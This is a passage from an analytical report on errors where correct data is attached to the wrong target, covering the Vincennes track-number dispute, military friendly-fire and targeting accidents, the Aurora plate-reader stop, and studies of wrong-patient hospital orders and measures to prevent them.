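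Dotterway tested the account statistically by calculating the correlation between altitude and distance in 15 readings from the ship's data. Fourteen readings were of the airliner, and one was of the aircraft that FC-1 selected. A correlation of −1 would mean that one quantity fell in a perfectly straight line as the other rose. The correlation was −0.293 with all 15 readings and −0.997 when she left out the reading of the aircraft that FC-1 selected.

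The airliner climbed steadily as it approached, so its 14 readings lie almost on a straight line. The other reading, at 110 miles and 11,900 feet, is so far from that line that including it nearly eliminates the correlation between distance and altitude. This is good evidence that the reading belongs to a second aircraft, but HMS Manchester's message had already established that there was one. The dispute is about what somebody said and how others understood it. The correlation shows only what was in the computers, and it would be the same if the operator at FC-1 had said nothing.

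Dotterway then collected 18 crew recollections of the airliner's altitude, and removed seven that were close to the true values and two that seemed out of place. The correlation between altitude and time in the remaining nine was −0.842, compared with −0.488 before, which suggests a steady descent. She concluded that eight crew members were probably seeing data from the A-6.

That conclusion is hard to accept, because removing the recollections that correctly showed a climb was bound to make the rest look more like a descent. The trend also depends heavily on one person's memory of 12,000 feet at 10:22. The other eight recollections are of altitudes between 5,500 and 7,800 feet at 10:23 or 10:24, and the correlation among them is only about −0.46.

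The inquiry's timeline also shows only one console selecting 4474 after the number was reassigned, and only for five seconds. Forty seconds later, the track disappeared from the ship's computers. The timeline gives the time of the selection only to the nearest minute, but even if it came at the end of 10:22, the track was gone by about 10:23:45. People who remembered an aircraft at 7,000 feet at 10:24 can't have been reading the A-6's current altitude from that track.

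A more plausible version of the theory needs only one operator to have read out the A-6's data. Others might then have heard "descending" and repeated it. But Dotterway acknowledged that it was unclear whether anyone had read the data aloud, and the inquiry's report contained no testimony from the operator at FC-1. The display would also have shown the A-6 110 miles to the south-east, while the airliner was about 20 miles to the north-north-east. A hurried operator might have looked only at altitude and speed, but would have had to overlook both the distance and the bearing.

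The reading of 11,900 feet didn't obviously indicate a descent either, because the A-6 was higher than the airliner had been on any earlier reading. To notice the descent, the operator would have had to watch the number fall during those five seconds, or somebody would have had to compare it with a later, lower figure. A careful operator could have seen the change, since an aircraft losing 3,000 feet a minute would drop 250 feet in five seconds.

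The tactical information coordinator is a bigger problem for the theory. He remembered that the airliner's number had changed to 4131, and said the change came when the airliner was more than 30 miles away. So he was one of the people least likely to look it up under the old number, but he was the main source of the reports that it was descending. He might have got the idea of a descent from someone else, but the reports he gave in the last half-minute need another explanation.

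The timing is another difficulty. Rogers places the question and answer at about 20 miles, more than a minute before he turned the firing key. According to Crowe's endorsement of the inquiry, the information reaching Rogers was correct until about 15 miles. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, when the A-6's track was probably already gone. But the operator who remembered a descent between 25 and 20 miles supports Rogers's timing. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether the operator reported that descent at the time or only came to believe in it later.

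The inquiry's finding that no "track crossover problem" had occurred on the data network doesn't refute Rogers's account. The finding concerned number 4131, which never referred to two aircraft at once. Rogers's account concerns number 4474, which referred first to the airliner and then to another aircraft.

It is well established that the track number was changed, that the old number was reused, and that the wrong aircraft was briefly selected. This may have produced one early report of a descent, but the later reports fit better with a confusion of distance and altitude, perhaps encouraged by the belief that an F-14 was attacking. Cox's account is more confident than this evidence justifies.

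### How much the descent report mattered

Even if Rogers received a true report about the wrong aircraft, it may not have changed his decision. Crowe thought altitude was unlikely to have been decisive. An aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one was approaching from a military airfield without answering warnings while the ship was already in a battle. Crist, however, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers told Dotterway that the confusion over track numbers was only one factor.

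The crew of USS Sides reached a different conclusion about the airliner. The ship's captain, David Carlson, noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and that Sides had detected no radar signals from it, and judged it not to be a threat. He faced less danger than Rogers, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner but didn't tell Vincennes because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information.

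The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on its data. But the large displays in front of him showed each aircraft's position, course and speed and could not show its current altitude. Someone had to select the aircraft at a console and read its altitude from a smaller screen.

Fogarty recommended giving crews the option of showing altitude on the large displays. Crowe suggested that these displays also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to keep switching between screens. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, such as a report that an aircraft was descending, before they influenced a decision to fire. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers could have made that check. Crist noted that a quick look at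 the officer's own console would have shown the altitude increasing, but the officer trusted the people reporting to him. To address the identification error, Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make the read gate follow the selected track automatically.

None of the published recommendations called for an alert when a track number changed. An altitude trend beside the aircraft's symbol would have made such an alert less necessary, because Rogers could have seen the airliner climbing without asking for it by track number.

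## Other accidents in which correct data was applied to the wrong target

It is still uncertain whether a reused track number misled the captain of the Vincennes, but the record is clearer for some other accidents. A few that people cite as cases of correct data applied to the wrong target were something else, or the evidence for them is thin.

The table compares six cases by whether the machine's output was correct, who connected it to the target, what identifier they used, and what would have exposed the mistake in time. Only the licence plate reader, which recognises characters in photographs, is a form of AI. The military cases involved conventional sensors, data links and weapons computers.

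| Case | Machine's output | Who made the binding | Identifier | What would have exposed the error | Binding error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora traffic stop, 2020 | Correct reading, wrong match | Software, then police | Plate number without its state | State or vehicle type | Yes |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Wrong, later correct | Aircrew | Coordinates and a description | The corrected coordinates, or the no-strike list | Yes |
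| Djibouti bombing, 2003 | No known fault | Navigators | Cross hairs | A final look at the cross hairs | Yes |
| Kandahar bombing, 2001 | Correct, by one account | Air controller | Unlabelled coordinates | The controller's own position | Probably |
| Missile test, 2017 | No known fault | A sailor, if anyone | A track on a display | A request to confirm | Unknown |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Incomplete | Nobody, as far as is known | Friend-or-foe replies | Knowledge that the equipment was faulty | Mainly misclassification |

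### A stolen motorcycle and a blue Dodge

On 2 August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls aged 6 to 17 out of a car at gunpoint. A plate reader at a nearby junction had flagged the car as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. Each US state issues its own plates, so a number may not identify a vehicle without the state.

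According to their own accounts in Aurora Police Department's *General Offense Hardcopy* (2021), the officers checked the alert before the stop. Officer Darian Dasko kept the plate reader's photograph on his screen to confirm the plate and see that the vehicle was a blue Dodge. His partner then read the plate on the parked car. Both checks were bound to succeed because the photograph showed the same car. They confirmed that the officers had found the car the plate reader had photographed, but the mistake was in linking that car to the theft record.

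Dasko also asked the dispatcher whether the plate or the vehicle was stolen, according to a sergeant who was listening. The dispatcher replied, "the vehicle". That was true of the motorcycle, but Dasko naturally applied it to the Dodge. The dispatcher added that the stolen vehicle was a yellow motorcycle only when Dasko read out the plate again after the stop. The officers then released everyone.

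Dasko recognised the car because the reader had flagged it several times in July. Those alerts all came from the same faulty match, so the repeats added no new evidence, though repetition can make a suspicion feel stronger.

Dasko called the error a "misread" and gave that as the reason when asking a support unit to take the car out of the system. The term suggests that the camera needed fixing, but a camera that read every plate perfectly would have produced the same alert. The system should have matched the state as well as the number. Failing that, displaying "yellow motorcycle, Montana" beside the photograph would probably have been enough. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Gilliam family describes the failure more accurately, as a match between the family's plate and the motorcycle's.

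The officers share responsibility for attaching the stolen-vehicle report to the wrong vehicle, because they could have asked for a description of the stolen one. Prosecutors called the incident "unacceptable and preventable" but brought no charges, according to KPBS's *No Charges For Colorado Officers Who Held Black Children At Gunpoint* (2021). The city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million, Style Magazine reported.

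### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew believed they were attacking a former Afghan intelligence headquarters about 400 metres away, which Afghan forces thought insurgents were using. The US investigation counted at least 30 deaths. MSF later raised the number to 42, according to US Central Command's memo *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

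*Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015), by the US commander in Afghanistan at the time, describes how the error developed. An air controller on the ground gave the crew the correct coordinates of the headquarters. But the crew had moved the aircraft about eight miles away after what they took for a missile attack, and its sensors were less accurate at that distance. When the crew entered the coordinates, the system led them to an open field more than 300 metres from the target. They looked for the closest large building and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description Afghan soldiers had passed on.

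The machine's output was wrong until the aircraft returned to its usual orbit, when the same coordinates led to the correct building. The coordinates and the description of the target now led the crew to different buildings. They kept to the description and stopped relying on the coordinates, and were applying a true description of the headquarters to the hospital.

A rough description such as "a large building" usually identifies a target less reliably than coordinates, because many buildings fit it. The crew may have trusted the description more because the coordinates had led them to an empty field. The disagreement between the two was still a sign that at least one of them had been matched to the wrong place.

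The soldiers on the ground couldn't easily resolve the confusion. The US commander there could see neither building. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette* on the strike explains that the commander had to interpret a description from the Afghan force. When the air controller in effect asked the crew to attack "the building", the two sides had different buildings in mind, and nothing in the exchange revealed this.

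The crew's headquarters at Bagram had another chance to catch the error. A minute before firing, the crew radioed in the target's coordinates, which were correct for the hospital. MSF had sent the same location to US commanders four days earlier, and it was on the no-strike list, the military's database of protected sites. The headquarters had access to the list, but nobody there noticed the match. The staff failed to connect two correct records of the same place, rather than connecting a record to the wrong place.

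The same difficulty prolonged the attack. About ten minutes into the strike, MSF began calling US officials and correctly reported that the hospital was under fire. But there was fighting all over Kunduz, and CENTCOM's memo says it was at first unclear who was attacking the hospital. The Americans did not connect the report with their own gunship until about 2:37, some 17 minutes after a call reached an officer at Bagram.

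The crew did not have the no-strike list because they had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, and the aircraft's electronic messaging then failed. US forces have since begun loading the list into aircraft systems in advance, according to CENTCOM (2016). This should help most if the computer automatically compares the list with the point the crew are aiming at, because a crew that is sure of its target has little reason to check the list.

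### Coordinates and cross hairs

If the usual explanation is correct, the bombing near Kandahar on 5 December 2001 is the purest example in this group. A US B-52 dropped a satellite-guided bomb on American soldiers and their Afghan allies, killing three Americans and five Afghans. An unnamed senior defence official later told reporters that an air controller had used a GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed its battery. The receiver restarted showing its own position, and the controller passed those coordinates to the bomber.

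In that account, the receiver gave its own position correctly, and the bomb went where the controller had sent it. The controller mistook the receiver's position for the target's because the coordinates were not labelled as either. A label reading "your position" might have prevented the mistake, as might a warning that the target was zero metres away.

The evidence for the battery explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Two U.S. Troops Die in 2nd 'Friendly Fire' Accident* (Rhem, 2001) reported the Pentagon's account from the same day, which gave no cause. Central Command had still not publicly explained the error when the battery explanation appeared in the press. The explanation is plausible, but it came from an anonymous official, whose account can't carry the same weight as a published investigation.

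In a similar accident in Djibouti in June 2003, a B-52 bombed US Marines, killing one. The Air Force's confidential investigation report, obtained by The Washington Times (2004), blamed the navigators for "rolling cross hairs onto a friendly position" and then failing to make sure that the cross hairs were on the correct target. The crew meant to drop a bomb, but they had pointed the system at the wrong place and skipped an existing check meant to catch this error.

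Pointing is often safer than typing a number, as Flight 655 suggests, because the symbol or image stays in view. But the user also has to notice if the pointer moves to the wrong object, as the cross hairs did in Djibouti.

### Wrong button or wrong track

On 22 June 2017 the US destroyer John Paul Jones tried to intercept a ballistic missile in a test, but its interceptor destroyed itself in flight. A sailor managing the ship's data links had accidentally marked the target as friendly, according to a source quoted in Military Times' *Sailor error led to failed US Navy ballistic missile intercept test* (2017). CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* reports that the head of the Missile Defense Agency ruled out the interceptor and the Aegis combat system as the root cause.

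This resembles a binding error, but the published accounts leave two possibilities open. The sailor may have selected the right track and pressed the wrong button, or may have meant to mark a different track, one that really was friendly, and selected the target by mistake. Only the second would be a binding error. The ship's computer would store a "friendly" label on the target in both cases, so an investigator couldn't tell them apart from the log alone and would have to ask the sailor or look for another track that should have received the label.

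The remedy depends on whether the sailor pressed the wrong button or selected the wrong track. The Pentagon's weapons tester blamed a design that let an operator break off an engagement "with the push of a button", without confirming it, according to Defense Daily's *SM-3 IIA missile defense test Hawaii reportedly fails*. A confirmation box might stop a sailor who had pressed the wrong button, but one who had selected the wrong track would probably confirm anyway, unless the box also named the track and warned that the interceptor would destroy itself.

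### When the label is wrong

Two shootdowns by US Patriot missile batteries in 2003 were different because the operators fired at the objects they meant to fire at, but the system had misclassified them. In March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had also classified as a missile.

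People also make this error without computers. In 1994, two US fighter pilots over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters they had mistaken for Iraqi Mi-24 Hinds (NDU Press, 2023).

The word "misidentification" is used both for attacking the wrong object and for misjudging what an object is. Campbell used it for Kunduz, where the crew attacked the wrong building. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) uses it for the loss of an F/A-18 in the Red Sea in December 2024, where the main error was misjudging what an object was. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had been defending an aircraft carrier against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces, fired at two jets returning to the carrier. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other.

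On the Gettysburg, the first jet appeared as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew had labelled the two jets "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Nothing published shows that anyone attached a true report of a real missile to a jet, which would have been a binding error.

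Binding may still have failed earlier. The ship's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which reads transponder replies, had several intermittent faults. In one, its replies did not always correlate with the network through which ships pool their radar data. If that happened here, the ship could have received a friendly reply that never appeared on the jet's track.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described a more specific failure in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. In his account, one operator received a friendly reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar so a helicopter could land safely, and when the radar found the jet again, somebody identified it as a missile. If so, the ship lost a correct identification along with the track. Eyer relied on what others had told him and wrote before the Navy released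 its investigation. The investigation confirms that the ship reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter until shortly before it fired.

The missing replies misled the crew because they thought the IFF was working. A new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Suppose that a working system receives replies from 98% of friendly aircraft and that missiles never reply. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the system is broken and receives nothing, silence is equally likely from either, so it can't help the crew tell them apart.

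A strike in Afghanistan in June 2014 involved a similar mistake. The crew of a US bomber saw muzzle flashes and asked air controllers on the ground about infrared strobes, which would have marked the soldiers below as friendly. The controllers answered "Negative", not realising that the aircraft's targeting pod could not detect such strobes, according to FEDweek's *Poor communication, execution led to friendly fire incident*. The bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan. The participants had treated the absence of a signal as information, rather than confusing one group of soldiers with another.

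### What accident reports can establish

Accident reports are good for establishing a sequence of events, especially where machines kept records. A single case can also prove that a mechanism is possible outside a laboratory. The Aurora officers' accounts, for example, show that software can read a plate correctly and still lead police to the wrong vehicle.

People can agree on what happened in an accident and still disagree about its cause. In the 2017 missile test, both sides accepted that the sailor had made a mistaken entry, but one account blamed the sailor and the Pentagon's tester blamed the design. The Djibouti investigator placed responsibility "squarely and solely" on the bomb-targeting crew, yet the Air Force then opened a second investigation. Eyer argues that the Navy tends to blame a ship's captain because this avoids awkward questions about wider failures. Many conclusions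 of the Gettysburg investigation remain secret, so outsiders can't fully judge whether the Navy did so in that case.

Hindsight is a particular problem for the last of the four questions. Once investigators know how an accident ended, they can nearly always find a clue that would have prevented it if someone had acted on it. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him, but also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him improve it. A person with seconds to decide may be unable to use information that is available only on somebody else's screen.

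A fairer standard is whether someone had both the clue and a reason to look at it before the harm occurred. The vehicle type in Aurora is a strong candidate, because Dasko was already asking the dispatcher about the theft. The corrected coordinates in Kunduz are another, since the crew had them in the aircraft. How often the same clue would raise a false alarm also matters, but investigators rarely know this because they study only the occasion when the clue was right.

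Accident reports, like Norman's anecdotes about slips, are almost useless for estimating how often these errors happen, because they leave out cases where someone caught the same mistake or it did no harm. Aurora's plate reader had made the same wrong match several times in July, and those alerts appear in the police report only because the August alert ended in a stop at gunpoint.

Accidents can also give a misleading picture of how common different kinds of error are, because people may catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose 1,000 false reports and 1,000 binding errors occur, and people catch 99% of the false reports but only 90% of the binding errors. Ten false reports and 100 binding errors would get through. If each of those caused an accident, binding errors would account for 91% of the accidents, even though the two kinds of error were equally common. If people caught binding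 errors more often than false reports, false reports would be overrepresented instead.

The six cases here were considered because they seemed to involve correct data and a wrong target, so they can't provide a rate either. To estimate a rate, a police force could review every plate-reader alert from one year, including those that led to no stop, and count how many matched a car to a theft record for a different vehicle.

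## Wrong-patient orders: how often they happen and what reduces them

Sometimes a doctor makes a sound decision about one patient and enters the order in another patient's record. Accident reports leave out most mistakes that somebody caught, but hospitals record many of them because clinicians order drugs, blood tests and scans through an electronic system that logs who ordered what, for whom and when. Researchers have used these logs to count thousands of wrong-patient orders and to test ways of preventing them, so these are the best measured of the errors similar to those described so far.

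Wrong-patient orders are related to the errors this report covers, but they usually involve a doctor's own decision attached to the wrong patient, not a misread machine report. The ordering systems are also mostly not AI. They are essentially databases with forms, which file each order under whichever patient's record is open and cannot detect that the doctor meant someone else.

*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the harm that misidentifying a patient can cause. In one, a clinician ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking the name "MC [male child] Jane Doe" for the mother's. In another, a hospital team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because someone had mistakenly opened another patient's record, which contained a genuine do-not-resuscitate order.

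### Counting mistakes from the order log

Few doctors file a report about an order they cancelled two minutes later. The retract-and-reorder measure avoids relying on them by searching the log for a telltale sequence:

1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

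If a doctor orders a chest X-ray for Mr Adams at 10:00, cancels it at 10:03 and orders one for Mr Baker at 10:04, the most likely explanation is that she meant the first order for Mr Baker.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested the measure in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* by telephoning clinicians soon after 223 flagged events. They confirmed 170 (76%) as wrong-patient orders. Some of the others were coincidences. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe clinicians who cancelled a duplicate order and then happened to order the same thing for another patient. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, a review of 15 studies, report that a second validation confirmed 67% of events. The 67%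 figure has a wide margin of error, so the two results are compatible.

Some record systems ask clinicians why they are cancelling an order, which seems like a simpler method. But in one study that Garrod and colleagues cite, "wrong patient" was an accurate reason only about 48% of the time. The method also relies on clinicians admitting mistakes.

Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page on this research programme, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. One clinician in six had placed at least one such order, and one inpatient in 37 had received an order meant for someone else. The four hospitals averaged about 1,300 wrong-patient orders each, whereas staff in another study had voluntarily reported an average of nine per hospital per year. The two figures come from different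 hospitals, and the higher one includes orders that staff quickly corrected, so the gap doesn't show that staff were hiding serious errors.

Garrod and colleagues found general rates of about 32 to 61 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 orders, and 142 to 202 in studies of emergency departments. All 15 studies in their review came from the United States, and many shared authors, including one who had worked on a third of the studies.

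Wrong-patient orders are a small share of the orders clinicians correct. In 2018, clinicians in the health system that Spector and colleagues studied placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within half an hour. They then placed 11,537 of the cancelled orders for a different patient (3% of cancellations, or about 54 per 100,000 orders) and re-entered 112,114 for the same patient with a changed detail, such as the dose or frequency. Some of those changes were not corrections of errors, but clinicians still seem to enter the wrong details much more often than they choose the wrong patient, at least among the mistakes they notice.

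### Why clinicians order for the wrong patient

Spector and colleagues report that in the telephone interviews, 80.6% of the confirmed errors came from interruptions and only 10.6% from choosing an adjacent name. Early researchers, who relied on surveys and focus groups, had blamed doctors' accidental clicks on the name above or below the one they wanted in a list.

In a typical case, a doctor is about to order something for one patient when a nurse asks about another. The doctor opens the second patient's record, deals with the question, and then places the first patient's order in the second patient's record. Garrod and colleagues review a study in which one clinician said coworkers take advantage of seeing a doctor sitting at a computer to ask questions.

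Clicking on the wrong name is a slip in Norman's sense, while staying in the wrong record is a mistake, because the user believes it is the right one. Spacing the names in the list further apart would help prevent only the first kind of error.

The 80.6% figure probably overstates how much hospitals could gain by preventing interruptions. People interrupt hospital doctors so often that many correct orders will also have come shortly after an interruption. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how often interruptions preceded wrong-patient orders with how often they preceded correct ones.

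### Errors the measure can't detect

The measure counts an error only if the clinician who made it quickly corrected it. Most importantly, it misses every wrong-patient order that nobody notices. It also misses orders that a pharmacist cancels, a nurse questions, or the doctor corrects after half an hour. In one study that Garrod and colleagues describe, pharmacists alone cancelled nearly half of medication errors of all kinds.

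The errors that the measure misses are unlikely to be a random sample. Nurses often realise that an order is wrong because it doesn't fit the patient's condition. A routine blood test would fit almost anyone, so nurses have no such clue, and the doctor who ordered it probably doesn't either. The measure may therefore undercount the wrong-patient orders that look most plausible.

The counts from Spector and colleagues imply about 106 events per 100,000 medication orders and 36 per 100,000 other orders. The measure can't show whether clinicians choose the wrong patient more often when they prescribe drugs or just reread prescriptions more carefully and so catch more mistakes.

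This matters when researchers use the measure to judge a remedy, as in all the studies below. Suppose that clinicians place 1,000 wrong-patient orders, correct 800 of them in time, and miss 200. Three invented remedies have very different effects:

| Remedy | Events the measure counts | Apparent change | Errors nobody corrects in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | | 200 |
| Prevents 30% of all errors | 560 | 30% fewer | 140 |
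| Prevents 300 errors that clinicians would have corrected anyway | 500 | 38% fewer | 200 |
| Prevents none, but helps clinicians notice 100 more | 900 | 13% more | 100 |

The remedy with the best score does nothing for patients, and the one with the worst score helps them most.

Spector and colleagues accept that the measure leaves out errors that reach patients and harm them. They argue that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and occur up to 100 times as often, which gives a trial enough events to analyse. Garrod and colleagues agree that near misses are a good proxy but warn against treating them as equivalent to harmful errors. The argument from shared causes is reasonable for why clinicians choose the wrong record. It can't hold for why the mistake goes unnoticed, because in a near miss the clinician noticed it.

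### Limiting clinicians to one open record

In 2016, the US government's SAFER guide, a set of recommended practices for electronic records, advised letting doctors open only one patient's record at a time. This advice was based on expert opinion, and it seems sensible if doctors make mistakes while switching between patients.

Jason Adelman, who developed the retract-and-reorder measure, then led a randomised trial comparing a record system that allowed only one open record with a version that allowed up to four. He discusses the trial in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* His team assigned 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system to one of the two versions between October 2015 and April 2017. The clinicians placed 12.1 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions, each a series of orders by one clinician for one patient.

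The limit made no detectable difference. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 sessions per 100,000 with the limit and 88.0 without it. The odds ratio was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20), where 1 would mean no difference. The rates per 100,000 were also close within each setting: 158 with the limit and 161 without it in emergency departments, 186 and 185 among inpatients, and about 8 for both in outpatient clinics.

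The trial was a weaker test than its size suggests, because clinicians who could open four records completed 66% of their sessions with only one open. Its best estimate is that the limit had no effect on errors, but the confidence interval includes a 10% reduction. A reduction of that size would have come entirely from the third of sessions in which clinicians would otherwise have had several records open, and it would mean that the extra records raised the risk in those sessions by about a third.

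Clinicians in the four-record group made more errors when they had more records open, but the link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for where people worked. Doctors on wards and in emergency departments open more records than those in clinics and also make more errors. Adelman suspects that having several records open is a sign of a busy workplace rather than a cause of mistakes.

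Studies in emergency departments, where clinicians switch between patients most, also found no significant benefit from limiting how many records can be open at once. *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order entry* (Canfield, Udeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 departments that reduced the maximum from four records to two. The rate of wrong-patient events went from 2.4 to 2.2 per thousand orders, according to *Limiting EMR Chart Access May Not Reduce Error Rates* (Schmitzberger, 2021), and the difference was not statistically significant. *Effect of number of open charts on intercepted wrong-patient medication orders* (Kannampallil, Manning and colleagues, 2018) found no significant decrease in such orders when one department went from four records to two, and no significant increase when it went back to four.

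Neither emergency study was randomised, and neither tested a limit of one open record. But together with the trial, they make a large benefit unlikely. Schmitzberger, an emergency physician, points out that limiting open records doesn't limit how many patients a doctor is looking after. The doctor still has to keep them all in mind, and may have to close one record and find another whenever someone asks a question.

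The limits also led to risky workarounds. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians told researchers they had used a colleague's login or given verbal orders. The SAFER guide has dropped its advice to allow only one open record.

### Asking clinicians to confirm the patient

Another approach is to help doctors notice when they are in the wrong record before they order. Adelman and colleagues compared two versions in a randomised trial of 4,028 clinicians, who completed 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to continue. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. A third group ordered as usual.

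Compared with ordering as usual, the odds ratio for wrong-patient orders was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98) with the click and 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) with re-entering the details. Because these errors are rare, the ratios mean roughly 16% and 40% fewer events. The two intervals don't overlap, so re-entry almost certainly worked better than the click.

A smaller project tested re-entry in the emergency department of a hospital in the Bronx. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that asked the clinician for the patient's initials and year of birth. It allowed one retry, in case of a typing mistake, and blocked the order after a second wrong entry. Wrong-patient order events fell 35%, from 6.1 a week to 4.

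That result agrees with the trial but adds little to it. The pilot lasted eight weeks and recorded only about 32 events, compared with the 49 expected at the old rate, and chance could explain much of the difference. The paper also says that the system helped cut the percentage of all near misses by 49%, but that figure is the relative fall in the emergency department's share of the hospital system's events, from 37% to 19%. The figures imply that events elsewhere rose from about 10 a week to 17, which would have reduced the department's share even if its own count had not changed.

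### Why typing works better than clicking

A clinician can click "continue" without reading anything, but to type a patient's initials and age, she has to remember them or read them from the screen. If the wrong record is open and she types the details of the patient she has in mind, she will find that they don't match. If she copies them from the screen, she has at least read part of the patient's identity and may notice that it is wrong.

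Informal remarks from doctors in the Bronx suggest that re-entry works largely by making people look. Lombardi and colleagues report that the doctors said the prompt had made them notice they had the wrong patient before they typed anything.

Re-entry also has a weakness, because clinicians in the Bronx could copy the patient's details from the top of the screen, which stayed visible behind the prompt. Lombardi and colleagues suggest that some did. Copied details always match, since they come from the same record the computer checks them against. The Aurora police made a similar check when they compared the car with the plate reader's own photograph of it. A stricter test would hide the patient's details until the clinician had typed them from memory or a note, but this would probably cause more delays and false alarms.

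A forced pause can also help. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five emergency departments where clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity after a 2.5-second delay. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first. The study wasn't randomised, but the reduction held up against a comparison group of inpatients. It falls between the reductions for the click and for re-entry, which would make sense if attention matters more than typing. But the hospitals and years were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

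### What the checks cost and whether they fade

Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session in the 2013 trial, according to Lombardi and colleagues. In their own pilot, it added 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for clinicians who were used to it. These delays are short, but they occur in every session, and nearly all sessions are for the right patient.

The time needed to prevent one error therefore depends on how common errors are. An extra 6.6 seconds per session adds up to about 183 hours over 100,000 sessions. This table is based on that figure, the error rates for the four-record group in the 2019 trial, and the assumption that re-entry prevents 40% of errors in every setting.

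| Setting | Sessions with a wrong-patient order, per 100,000 | Prevented by re-entry | Clinician time per session prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 185 | 74 | 2.5 hours |
| Emergency department | 161 | 65 | 2.8 hours |
| Outpatient | 8 | 3 | 56 hours |

Re-entry looks hard to justify in outpatient clinics, where preventing an error takes over 20 times as long as it does on a ward. Even on a ward, it takes 2.5 hours of re-entry to prevent one error that the doctor would have caught within minutes. If near misses are 100 times as common as errors that reach a patient, and re-entry reduces both by the same proportion, preventing one error that reaches a patient would take about 250 hours.

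Green and colleagues found that clinicians looked at their confirmation step for 4.2 seconds on average, and that each event prevented took 1.5 hours of physician time, or about 1,300 confirmations. Lombardi and colleagues say that clinicians in the same study backed out of about one session in 200 because they had chosen the wrong patient. That is six or seven times in 1,300 confirmations, so most of the mistakes that clinicians caught at this step did not show up as prevented events. In many cases the doctor would probably have noticed before placing the order anyway. But some may have been errors that nobody would have corrected in time, and preventing those doesn't change the retract-and-reorder count.

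People often stop paying attention to a prompt they see dozens of times a day, which hospital researchers call alert fatigue. In the five emergency departments, most of the prompt's effect lasted, with the rate of wrong-patient orders 30% below its original level at first and still 24.8% below it after two years. The evidence on whether the effect of re-entry lasts is less direct, because the 2013 trial ended within seven months and the Bronx pilot within two.

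### Photographs of patients

A photograph beside the patient's name reminds the clinician who the order is for, without interrupting their work. Unlike the checks above, it relies on the patient's face. Two patients may share a surname and an age, but a doctor who has just spoken to one of them will usually notice if the photograph shows someone else.

Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2.56 million orders in a Boston emergency department that had begun photographing patients at registration. Wrong-patient events occurred at a rate of 186 per 100,000 orders for patients without a photograph and 133 per 100,000 for those with one. After adjustment for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds ratio for patients with a photograph was 0.57.

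Staff photographed fewer of the sickest patients, who were often too ill to be asked when they arrived. These patients also had fewer wrong-patient orders, so this difference made photographs look less effective than they were, and the adjustment strengthened the result. Other differences between patients with and without photographs could have made photographs look more effective than they were. For example, some photographs came from earlier visits, and clinicians may be less likely to confuse a patient they already know with someone else.

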